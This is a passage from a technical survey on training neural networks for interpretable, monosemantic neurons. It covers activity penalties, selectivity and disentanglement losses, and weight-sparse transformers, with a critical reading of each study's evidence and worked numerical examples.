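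In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) replaced the assumption of independent factors with an exact condition for linear networks. The condition depends mostly on whether the factors can take their extreme values together. For example, suppose two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons need biases of 1 each, and the squares of these biases add up to 2. If both factors can be −1 at once, a single neuron that represents their sum needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4, so separate neurons incur a smaller penalty. But if that combination never occurs and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, so mixing incurs a smaller penalty.

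For two factors with averages of zero, the full condition for separate neurons is

m² + 2w₁w₂c > w₁²m₁² + w₂²m₂²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Here m₁ and m₂ are the lowest values of the two factors, m is the lowest value of w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ in the data, and c is the average of e₁e₂. (If a factor reaches further below zero than above it, one reverses its sign first.) Because the lowest values matter so much, a single example can decide the outcome. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' experiments, removing one data point turned a network with separate neurons into one with mixed neurons.

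The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. One ReLU network had to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers from the data made its neurons mix the two. Correlating the answers had less effect as long as every combination still occurred.

The theory assumes that the network reproduces the factors perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very improbable combinations of factors. An energy penalty could therefore still produce mixed neurons, even in a network with ample capacity, if certain combinations of features rarely or never occur in the training data.

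### One active neuron at a time

Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active on each input, the strictest form of sparse activity, and still found polysemantic neurons. This suggests that sparse activity is not enough to make neurons monosemantic. They describe the result without figures, so it is hard to judge how polysemantic the neurons were or whether wider layers would have helped. They explain the result with an example that can be checked by hand.

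Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together. Each is followed by its own word. The network has to predict the next word from its only neuron, which is either on or off.

If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's word with certainty when the neuron is on. When it is off, the network has to divide its prediction equally among three words. The loss is

¼ × 0 + ¾ ln 3 = 0.824.

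If the neuron is on for both A and B, two words always remain possible, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, but a network that represents fewer distinctions than there are features has no superposition.

The reason is that the loss equals ln 4 minus the information the neuron conveys, and an on-off neuron conveys the most information when it is on half the time. A neuron that responds only to one rare feature conveys very little. With 100 equally common features, the loss is 4.55 for a monosemantic neuron and 3.91 for a neuron that responds to 50 of them.

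In the four-feature example, a direct penalty on polysemanticity has to outweigh the difference of 0.131. (The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.) If P₁ is the score of the monosemantic neuron and P₂ that of the polysemantic one, training prefers the monosemantic neuron only if

λ(P₂ − P₁) > 0.131.

If the score is the effective number of features, P₁ is 1 and P₂ is 2, so λ must be above 0.131. If the score is 1 − r, where r is the strongest response as a share of the total, P₁ is 0 and P₂ is 0.5, so λ must be above 0.262. In both cases, the network's predictions become worse by 0.131 nats. An L1 penalty cannot reverse the preference in a model where exactly one neuron is on for every input, because the total activity is always the same.

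Squared error gives a different result. Suppose the network outputs a probability for each word, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, which is 1 for the right word and 0 for the others. If the neuron is on only for A, the error is zero for A and 2/3 for each of the other features, which averages 0.5. If it is on for A and B, the error is 0.5 for every feature. The average error is the same in both arrangements, so even a tiny penalty would decide between them.

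If A is twice as common as each of the others, squared error favours the monosemantic neuron, with a loss of 0.40 against 0.47, while the word-prediction loss is 0.659 for both arrangements. Squared error may partly explain how Jermyn and colleagues got monosemantic neurons without a higher loss, but their networks also had more neurons than features. If the four-feature network had a separate neuron for each feature, it could predict every word perfectly, and sharing neurons would have no advantage under either loss. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless believe that no change of architecture will make language models fully monosemantic, because these models do not train on squared error.

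### Activity penalties in language models

More recent work has applied activity penalties to larger language models, often to save computation, since a computer can skip the multiplications that involve an inactive neuron. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) added an L1 penalty to the MLP layers of models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each of these layers has 5,632 neurons. An average of 911 were active without the penalty, compared with fewer than 30 at the recommended strength. Average accuracy on seven standard tests barely changed, from 46.4 to 46.2 per cent. At the highest strength, performance had begun to fall, and fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average, although a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred.

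This shows that training can make a language model's activity very sparse with little loss in performance. Cetin and colleagues were studying efficiency, which is a separate question from whether the neurons became easier to interpret. The neurons could still be polysemantic. With 30 of 5,632 neurons active, the average neuron is active on about 0.5 per cent of tokens. A neuron could be active that often by responding to 5,000 unrelated features that each occur once in a million tokens.

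*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) penalises the number of non-zero activations instead of their size. It uses a smooth approximation to this count during training and applies a stronger penalty in layers where an inactive unit saves more computation. *FactorEngram* (2026) applies an L1 penalty to an added memory module, but not to the model's ordinary neurons, so that each short sequence of words draws on only a few of the module's learned components.

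Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, examined what individual units respond to in models trained with a fixed limit on activity instead of a penalty. In all but the last two layers, the model keeps only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in its hidden state and sets the rest to zero. They phased in the limit over the first fifth of training.

The units became more selective. Takahashi and colleagues measured the entropy of each unit's activation over the vocabulary, which is higher when the activation is spread more widely. Entropy was between 6 and 7 in the limited layers, compared with above 9 in the early layers of an ordinary model and around 8 to 9 near its output. Some units also affected the model's output as expected. Raising the activation of a unit associated with "work" made the model write about engines and power plants, though raising one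 associated with numbers produced little more than a string of number words.

These results are weaker evidence for monosemantic neurons than they may seem. The baseline is the residual stream of an ordinary model, where there was less reason to expect individual numbers to be meaningful. A unit that is active on fewer tokens also tends to have lower entropy, even if those tokens are unrelated.

Takahashi and colleagues therefore added a measure of whether the tokens are related. They compared the embeddings of the tokens that activate a unit most and calculated the entropy of the similarities. The entropy fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. But the measure depends on how much the similarities vary, not on how high they are. A unit whose tokens are all equally unrelated would get a low value, just like a unit whose tokens all have the same meaning.

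The limit also reduced accuracy more than the paper's phrase "largely on par" suggests. In the largest model, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, fell from 64 to 33 per cent.

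## Penalising a selectivity score directly

An activity penalty can improve a polysemanticity score even when the penalty doesn't include that score. When Dreyer and colleagues trained an image network with an L1 penalty on its activations, its neurons became more specific and less polysemantic by the scores described earlier. A direct penalty puts a score for each neuron into the loss. Several groups have tried this with quite different scores, and some of them have trained networks to make their neurons less selective rather than more.

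### Selectivity for a class

In a labelled image dataset, the labels provide a ready-made score. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured how strongly a neuron prefers one class of images to the rest. Their neurons are channels of convolutional networks, and they average each channel's activation over all positions in the image. If μ₁ is a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average activation on all the other classes, its class selectivity index is

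SI = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. The training loss is

total loss = task loss − α × (average SI),

so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. Leavitt and Morcos take the average within each layer first and then across layers, which stops the widest layers from dominating. They compute the index on each training batch. This works because there are few classes: a batch of 4,096 images contains about 20 from each of the 200 classes in the dataset Tiny ImageNet.

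They trained 20 networks at each setting. Without the extra term, ResNet18 had an average selectivity of 0.35 on Tiny ImageNet and a test accuracy of 51.6 per cent. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Two other networks, trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR10, did not become more accurate, but their accuracy fell little. ResNet20's selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 while its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points.

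Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly at the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and was about 25 per cent at an α of 5.

Leavitt and Morcos ruled out several uninteresting explanations for their results. In ResNet20, a positive α left many neurons permanently inactive, but an activation function that prevents this did not restore accuracy. Most neurons still responded to over 80 per cent of the images when accuracy had already dropped by 5 points, so they had not become selective simply by becoming inactive. With a negative α, selectivity might have moved from single neurons into combinations of neurons, so they searched for the rotation of each layer that made selectivity as high as possible. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed.

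At first sight, this is bad news for anyone who wants monosemantic neurons. But class selectivity is a poor measure of monosemanticity. If a neuron responds equally to k of C classes and not at all to the others, then, ignoring ε,

SI = (C − k) / (C + k − 2).

With 200 classes, a neuron that responds to two unrelated classes has an index of 0.99, and one that responds to ten has an index of 0.91. A neuron that detects only fur might respond to 100 classes and have an index of 0.34. The index therefore hardly penalises the typical polysemantic neuron, but strongly penalises a monosemantic neuron whose feature occurs in many classes.

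ResNet18's natural average selectivity of 0.35 corresponds to a neuron that responds equally to about 97 classes. Raising this average mostly means discouraging features that many classes share, so the loss of accuracy is not surprising. Restricting the term to the last three layers gave similar results, so the damage does not seem to come mainly from the early layers, which detect edges and textures. Leavitt and Morcos studied whether networks need class-selective neurons, and did not test whether people found the more selective networks easier to understand.

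### One object part for each filter

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) aimed to make each channel, or filter, in a network's upper layers respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. Their method needs the usual class labels but no part labels.

A filter produces a map of n × n activations, one for each position in the image. Zhang and colleagues compare this map with a set of templates. There is one positive template for each position, with its highest value there. The values fall with distance, reach zero a quarter of the map's width away, and become negative beyond that. A single negative template, with the same negative value everywhere, describes a map that should be empty. The loss for a filter is

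Loss = −I(X; T),

where I is the mutual information between the filter's maps X and the templates T. It is high when each map clearly fits one template and different maps fit different ones.

Zhang and colleagues show that this loss equals a constant plus the uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and the uncertainty about where in the image the part is. The loss penalises a filter that responds to both the heads and the legs of cats, because its map has two peaks and the location is therefore uncertain. It also penalises a filter that responds to cat heads and car fronts, because that filter is active on two categories. During training, each filter's category is the one whose images currently activate it most.

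They applied the loss to the top convolutional layer of four networks already trained on ImageNet, and to a new layer added above it. To test the filters, they used images in which people had outlined the parts of animals. A filter matches a part in an image if the area where the filter is most active overlaps enough with the part's outline. A filter's part interpretability is the proportion of images in which it matches the part it matches most often. The table gives the results for six animals in the Pascal VOC dataset, with the value for the ordinary network first.

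| Network | Part interpretability | Accuracy, one animal against the rest (%) | Accuracy, six animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.35 → 0.65 | 95.4 → 93.9 | not tested |
| VGG-M | 0.36 → 0.71 | 96.8 → 94.2 | 81.9 → 88.0 |
| VGG-S | 0.26 → 0.39 | 97.7 → 95.5 | 78.2 → 86.1 |
| VGG-16 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 98.7 → 95.4 | 89.7 → 91.6 |

Interpretability improved in every network. The test used human annotations that were not part of the loss, so it provides better evidence than most experiments with direct penalties. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points when the network had to recognise one animal, but rose when it had to tell six apart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make later learning easier.

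The comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the added layer or the mask, which multiplies each map by its best-fitting template. The mask removes activations far from the peak, and this alone could improve the overlap with a small part. The interpretability measure also uses only the part that a filter matches best and only images of the filter's own category, so a filter that reliably matches heads gets a high value even if it sometimes responds to legs or cars.

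The loss is also based on a narrow idea of a feature. A filter for fur would be active all over the image and in many categories, so the loss would penalise it even though it has one meaning. The left and right eyes of an animal may need separate filters. Most of the filters came to represent heads. Zhang and colleagues planned other kinds of filter for textures and for parts that several categories share. A follow-up, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), presents the method as a general-purpose layer, but it is still restricted to object parts.

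### Similarity to the inputs a neuron has already responded to

A loss that does not need class labels comes from Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*. Let h be the list of numbers a neuron receives and w its weights. Foote defines the neuron embedding of an input as the list of products

e = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, …).

Adding these up gives the neuron's total before the bias and the nonlinear function. The embedding therefore records which inputs made the neuron respond. If a neuron responds to cats through one set of inputs and to cars through another, the two embeddings point in different directions. Computing the embedding requires no outside model, and the embedding has a useful gradient because it depends directly on the neuron's weights.

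During training, Foote keeps a running average of the inputs h that activated each neuron. Each time the neuron is active, the loss increases by

1 − cos(average embedding, current embedding).

To see what this measures, suppose a neuron has two meanings with embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other, and that the rarer meaning accounts for a fraction q of its activations. If the running average is accurate, the expected loss per activation is

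1 − √((1 − q)² + q²).

The loss is 0.29 if the two meanings are equally common. If one is 50 times as common as the other, about the ratio Foote found for one neuron in GPT-2, the loss is only 0.02, so the penalty on rare meanings is weak.

Foote tested the loss on a sparse autoencoder, not on the original network. The original network had 64 hidden neurons and recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 94 per cent accuracy. The autoencoder had 512 units, and Foote switched the new loss on after about 40 per cent of its training.

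| Measure | Standard autoencoder | With the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between a unit's embeddings | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Drop in digit accuracy when using the reconstruction (points) | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Units active on an average input (%) | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| Units that never activate (%) | 23.8 | 3.7 |

The smaller distance shows that the optimisation worked, since the loss contains nearly the same quantity. More surprisingly, far fewer units were dead, and each unit responded to more inputs. Foote speculates that the units came to represent single but broader features. One of them responded to lines and curves across the middle of the image and raised the probability of a 9, a 6 or a 4. Foote tentatively thinks such units are easier to understand and invites readers to look for themselves, but so far this is only an impression.

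A unit can also reach zero loss by having only one non-zero weight, because every embedding that activates it then points the same way. It could therefore copy one of the 64 original neurons, keep all of that neuron's meanings, and still get a perfect score. This would make units broader and reconstructions worse, as in Foote's results, but nobody has checked whether it happened.

More recent work on autoencoders penalises something other than the score and uses the score to check the result. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) proposes two new penalties for autoencoders that keep only the k strongest units for each input. One is an L1 penalty on the units that are not kept, and the other concentrates activity on fewer units. In one comparison, the same unit represented the same concept with and without the L1 penalty, but its monosemanticity score rose from 0.53 to 0.87 with the penalty because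 the images that activated it became more alike. The L1 penalty also tended to reduce the number of dead units, whereas the other penalty tended to increase it.

### Overlap between words

The two penalties of *SAFR*, one for important words and one for correlated pairs, rest on a definition of polysemanticity that does not refer to individual neurons. If hᵢ is the list of activations for word i in a text, and ĥᵢ is the same list scaled to length one, the polysemanticity of word i is

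Pᵢ = Σ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the other words in the text. The first penalty is the sum of √(Pᵢ/E) over the words, where E is the number of activations in each list. A mask placed before it learns which words matter for the task and suppresses the rest. The second penalty applies to pairs of words that the network's attention mechanism links strongly, and it is high if their representations overlap too little.

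Like the dimensionality score from the toy models, this measure stays the same when the axes are rotated. *SAFR* can therefore reduce interference between words without making any neuron monosemantic.

The experiments used a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The test of interpretability was to delete the 30 per cent of words to which the network devoted the most capacity and measure how far accuracy fell. On the SST-2 dataset, accuracy fell by 18.2 points with both penalties and by 9.3 points with only the mask, but rose by 3.2 points in an ordinary network. On the longer reviews in the IMDB dataset, it fell by 27.0 points with both penalties, 14.4 with only the mask, and 4.0 in an ordinary network.

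So the penalties make capacity a better guide to which words the network relies on. This is a useful kind of interpretability, but it is different from having neurons with single meanings. Encouraging overlap between correlated words did not clearly help. On IMDB, the penalty for important words on its own gave a slightly larger fall (28.2 points) and slightly higher accuracy on the full reviews (78.6 against 78.2 per cent). The ordinary network's accuracy was 80.9 per cent, and strong penalties brought accuracy close to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

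### Training against monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, instead propose training against monosemantic neurons to improve a network. They suspect that large language models perform well partly because they have fewer such neurons. Their main evidence comes from the Pythia family of language models. When they switched off a neuron that responds to French text, the loss on French increased a lot in a small model and much less in a large one.

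Redundancy could also explain this. If a large model has several neurons for French, it can do without any one of them, even if they are all monosemantic. Leavitt and Morcos warn against experiments that remove single neurons for this reason.

The score that Wang and colleagues use compares a neuron's activation z on one input with its average z̄ and variance S² over earlier inputs:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S².

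Under this score, a neuron counts as monosemantic if its activation is usually near its average and occasionally far from it. Calculating it requires no list of features and means storing only a running mean and variance for each neuron.

Simply replacing a high activation with the average does not have the desired effect. Suppose a neuron's average is 1 and it has an activation of 7 on a picture of a cat. If the next layer receives 1 instead, it lacks information about the cat, and training responds by pushing the neuron's activation up, perhaps to 8. Wang and colleagues solve this by passing on

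z′ = −z + (z̄ + z),

where training treats the part in brackets as a fixed number. The next layer still receives 1, but the gradient changes sign, so training now pushes the neuron down towards 6. The next layer also has to learn to recognise cats from other neurons. This is a module inserted into the network and not a penalty in the loss, though it has a similar purpose. In the main experiments it acts only on the neuron with the highest score in each batch, and Wang and colleagues remove it after training.

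The improvements were small. The language model BERT's average score on a set of language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after tuning. Most of the 0.6-point gain came from two tests, which covered grammatical acceptability and whether one sentence follows from another. Simply passing on the average, which should not make neurons less monosemantic, gave 79.6 or 79.8 depending on how the gradient was handled. Three image classifiers improved by between 0 and 0.2 percentage points without tuning. The untuned method changed rainfall forecasting errors by less than 0.02 per cent, while tuning reduced one error measure by 0.5 per cent and another by 3.8 per cent.

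But φ measures how unusual an activation is, and not how many meanings it has. If a neuron is on for a fraction p of inputs and off for the rest, its score when it is on is

φ = (1 − p)/p.

A neuron that responds only to French, which appears in 5 per cent of inputs, has a score of 19. A neuron that responds to five unrelated features, each in 0.1 per cent of inputs, has a score of 199. The method would rate the polysemantic neuron as more monosemantic and suppress it first.

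The gains could also have come from preventing the network from relying too heavily on any one neuron. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, does this too. Dreyer and colleagues found that dropout made the neurons of an image network more redundant but also clearer and more specific to a class, so spreading information over more neurons doesn't have to make them polysemantic.

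### The reply, and what the two sides measure

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* that monosemanticity should be encouraged. They first dispute the link between monosemanticity and model size, using a measure based on each neuron's weights and bias. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion-parameter one, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. Two larger versions of GPT-2 are more monosemantic than a smaller one. Differences in training data and methods also make comparisons between models unreliable.

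They then compared models before and after preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model which kind people prefer. The measure is the product of a neuron's bias and the length of its weight vector, and a lower product is supposed to indicate more features. In three versions of GPT-2, preference training raised the measure in the early layers and lowered it in later ones. However, in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases, so the measure would wrongly indicate more features in the monosemantic neurons. This makes it hard to know what an increase means in a real model.

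For their own penalty, Yan and colleagues use a different measure, the similarity between a layer's activations on different inputs. If each row of the matrix Z contains the activations on one input, scaled to length one, the penalty is

‖ZZᵀ − I‖²,

which is the sum of the squared cosine similarities between all pairs of different inputs. They add it with a weight of 0.0001 to the loss for preference training, in one layer of the model.

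The trained models behaved better on most tests, according to GPT-3.5, which judged whether each answer met a given criterion. For the base Llama 2 7B model, 56 per cent of answers passed on a toxicity dataset, compared with 44 per cent after ordinary preference training and 50 per cent with an L1 penalty. The gains were smaller for Llama 3, where the L1 penalty did slightly better on toxicity (58 against 57 per cent). Performance also depended strongly on which layer had the penalty.

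The penalty does not necessarily make neurons more monosemantic. Rotating the axes of a layer does not change the cosine similarity between two inputs' activations, so the penalty is the same for monosemantic neurons and for any rotated mixture of them. It can even discourage monosemantic neurons. Two French texts should both activate a neuron for French, but this makes their activations more similar, which the penalty discourages.

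The argument that connects the penalty to superposition also has a gap. Yan and colleagues consider a linear layer in which the directions of different features are at right angles, so WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D. They conclude that if XᵀX = I, the matrix of similarities between inputs, XᵀDX, is also diagonal. This is true if all the entries of D are equal, but not in general. For example, if D has the entries 1 and 2 and X is a rotation by 45 degrees, the similarity between the two inputs is 0.5.

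As evidence of interpretability, Yan and colleagues list the tokens associated with the most prominent neurons at various depths. In the last layer of the model trained on toxic text, these include "killed", "destroyed" and "injured". The list looks coherent, but they give one only for the model trained with the penalty, so it cannot show that the penalty made the neurons easier to interpret.

A small example shows that the two sides are not measuring the same thing. Take a layer with four neurons and four equally common inputs, each of which activates a different neuron with a value of 1. The similarity between inputs is zero, which is ideal for Yan and colleagues. Each neuron has an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so φ is 3 when it is active. Now rotate the layer so that the activations are

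(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

The similarity between inputs is still zero. But φ is now only 1 for the last three neurons, and the first neuron has the same activation on every input. The layer is now much less monosemantic by Wang and colleagues' measure, but just as monosemantic as before by Yan and colleagues' measure. Both groups' performance results could therefore be correct, but we can't conclude from either result whether a network performs better when its neurons have fewer meanings.

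### A direct penalty in a small language model

The experiment closest to the original proposal is a small one in hisku's blog post *Training for Interpretability*. hisku trained a six-layer language model with about 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. The score is the entropy of a neuron's activation over a set of semantic categories. It is zero if all the activation is in one category, such as animals, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if the activation is divided equally among four. The penalty is λ times this entropy. For comparison, hisku also tried a penalty on correlations between neurons, an L1 penalty, and a rule that keeps only the most active 10 per cent of neurons in each layer.

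| Method | Change in polysemanticity score | Change in perplexity (baseline 19.8) | Monosemantic neurons, out of 20 checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | none | 5 |
| Entropy penalty, λ = 0.001 | about −20% | +0.5 | 7 |
| Correlation penalty, λ = 0.01 | about +15% | +1.5 | 4 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.001 | about −5% | +3 | not given |
| Top 10% of neurons | about −30% | +0.7 | 9 |

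As expected, the entropy penalty lowered its own score, with little harm to the model. But the difference between seven clear neurons out of 20 and five could easily be chance, and even nine against five is weak evidence. At λ = 0.1 the model collapsed and the polysemanticity score rose. Neurons trained with the penalty also tended to specialise in broad categories rather than specific concepts. This is expected, because a neuron that responds to dogs and whales has zero entropy if both are classed as animals.

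The correlation penalty reduced correlations between neurons by about 40 per cent but made the neurons more polysemantic. This is possible because two neurons can be uncorrelated even if each has several meanings. The result does not directly refute that of Yan and colleagues, whose penalty compares inputs rather than neurons. Keeping only the most active neurons worked better than the direct penalty, though about 35 per cent of the neurons in that model never activated on the validation data.

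In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) compute a "reasons vector" for each neuron, using a philosophical theory of what makes one thing a reason for another. They show that networks can be trained to have stronger reasons, and report that this improves robustness and fairness. But their theory allows a neuron to take part in several concepts, so a neuron with stronger reasons doesn't necessarily have fewer meanings.

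### Why a penalty without labels needs assumptions

The failure of decorrelation is an example of a general problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that no method can guarantee finding a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. A representation is disentangled if each of its dimensions corresponds to one of the independent factors that generated the data, such as the size or colour of an object.

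The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Some process g turns them into an image, x = g(z₁, z₂). Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal. A process that first undoes the mixing and then applies g would produce exactly the same images from them, so someone who sees only the images cannot know which pair of factors is real. If a network has one neuron for z₁ and another for z₂, the neurons are perfectly disentangled when the z's are the real factors, but both are mixed when the u's are.

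The same construction works for other distributions, because one can reshape each factor into a normal distribution, rotate the factors, and then reverse the reshaping. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, explains that changing any one of the original factors then changes all the new ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasises that more data would not help, because even an infinite number of images would be compatible with both sets of factors.

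Label-free penalties may still work because the theorem covers arbitrary data, while real data may have a structure that a penalty can exploit. For example, if features are rare and the network combines them linearly, most inputs contain at most one of any two features and lie along the features' directions, so a 45-degree rotation produces a detectable difference. This is why an L1 penalty can separate rare features. The filter loss of Zhang and colleagues relies on an object part occurring in one place and in one category, and Foote's loss relies on a feature always reaching a neuron through the same inputs. If such an assumption is false, training can reach a low penalty with neurons that mix or split the real features.

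Networks trained to classify images or predict words have targets, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But these targets rarely determine the intermediate features. The label "cat" does not determine whether ears and whiskers should have separate neurons, nor does the next word in a sentence determine which concepts a model should use to predict it. A penalty therefore has to supply that information through its assumptions, and a low penalty value cannot confirm that those assumptions are true.

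## Penalising connections: networks with mostly zero weights

The penalties described so far act on what neurons respond to or how often they are active. Another option is to limit each neuron's number of connections, because a neuron with few inputs can combine only a few things. Jermyn and colleagues tried fixed sparse connections in their toy networks, without success. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and let training determine which weights those are (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

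Leo Gao explains in a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, how penalising connections differs from penalising activity. If the features are the model's neurons and residual channels (the individual numbers in the residual stream), sparse weights ensure that most features are not connected to most others. Sparse weights alone do not guarantee that the features are these neurons and channels.

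### Why scarce connections discourage sharing

In a weight-sparse network, connections are scarcer than neurons, because a layer can have more neurons without having more nonzero weights.

Penalising connections discourages the network from spreading a feature over several residual channels. Suppose one neuron detects a feature and three later neurons use it. If the feature has a single channel, the network needs one connection to write it and three to read it. If the feature is spread over four channels, the network needs four connections to write it and 12 to read it.

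Putting two features on one neuron usually saves no connections. Two neurons that each read from one channel and write to another use four connections in total. A shared neuron also uses four, two to read and two to write, and each feature then triggers the other's output. Sharing does save a connection if both features should have the same effect, because the neuron then needs only one outgoing weight. Limiting connections therefore removes much of the incentive for polysemantic neurons, but it can still favour a neuron that responds to two unrelated features that should have the same effect.

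### Training with a fixed number of weights

Most of the models are transformers with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, trained on Python code. Each training step first updates every weight, including those that are currently zero, then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix has the entries 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02 and can keep two, its entries become 0.9, 0, 0.3 and 0. A weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes its absolute value large enough to be kept.

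The designer chooses what fraction of the weights in each matrix may be nonzero, using the same fraction for every matrix. The fraction starts at 100 per cent and falls steadily to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. The limit also applies to the biases and to the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into numbers. Gao and colleagues exempted a table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights would not have to store that information. They also kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron, to reduce the number of dead neurons.

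This is strictly a constraint, not a penalty. Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on a smooth approximation to the number of nonzero weights, but on a toy language task it gave a slightly higher loss than the constraint at every level of sparsity. Strong penalties often set all the weights to zero, after which the model could not learn, so the researchers had to stop the penalty from reducing the number of nonzero weights below a minimum.

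The models also mildly limit activity. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes a result, it keeps only the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values. A mild limit helped, but a much tighter one made the models worse. Sparse weights also made activity in the residual stream sparser, even without a direct limit on it.

### Counting the parts of a circuit

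A circuit is the smallest set of neurons and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some code, such as a single or a double closing quote. They measure interpretability by how small the circuits for these tasks are.

To find a circuit, they give every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser then looks for the switch settings that minimise the task loss plus a small penalty for each node left on. A switch has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for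 the right answer. Circuit size is the number of edges (nonzero weights) between the remaining nodes, averaged over the tasks.

By this measure, circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with no limit on its weights) that had a similar pretraining loss. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, because switching off only their nodes severely damaged performance.

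Part of this difference comes from measuring circuit size by the number of edges. Ten neurons and the ten channels they read from have 100 edges between them in a dense model, but might have 15 in a sparse one. The sparse circuit would count as much smaller even though it has just as many nodes.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead. He trained four two-layer models on simple stories, one dense with 1.4 million weights and three sparse with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. On two tasks that required choosing the right pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. The main result therefore mostly holds with this fairer count, but Drori's experiment does not confirm the figure of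 16.

### Width and compute

For a network of a given total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because there are more possible places for the connections and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

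The researchers have not been able to scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for this but only about 60 trillion in its other units, and calculations with scattered nonzero weights generally cannot use the faster units. Another reason is that training computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros.

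Gao and colleagues think the method could be improved, for example by combining sparse weights with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. But they think weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They would like to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and search them for patterns that larger dense models might share.

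### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The clearest published circuit determines whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quote. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and uses attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies values mainly from the positions where the query and key match best.

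The first MLP layer contains two important neurons. One is positive on both single and double opening quotes, so it detects a quote. The other is positive on a double quote and negative on a single quote, so its sign indicates the type. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the final position is constant and positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the text. The output then favours the matching closing quote.

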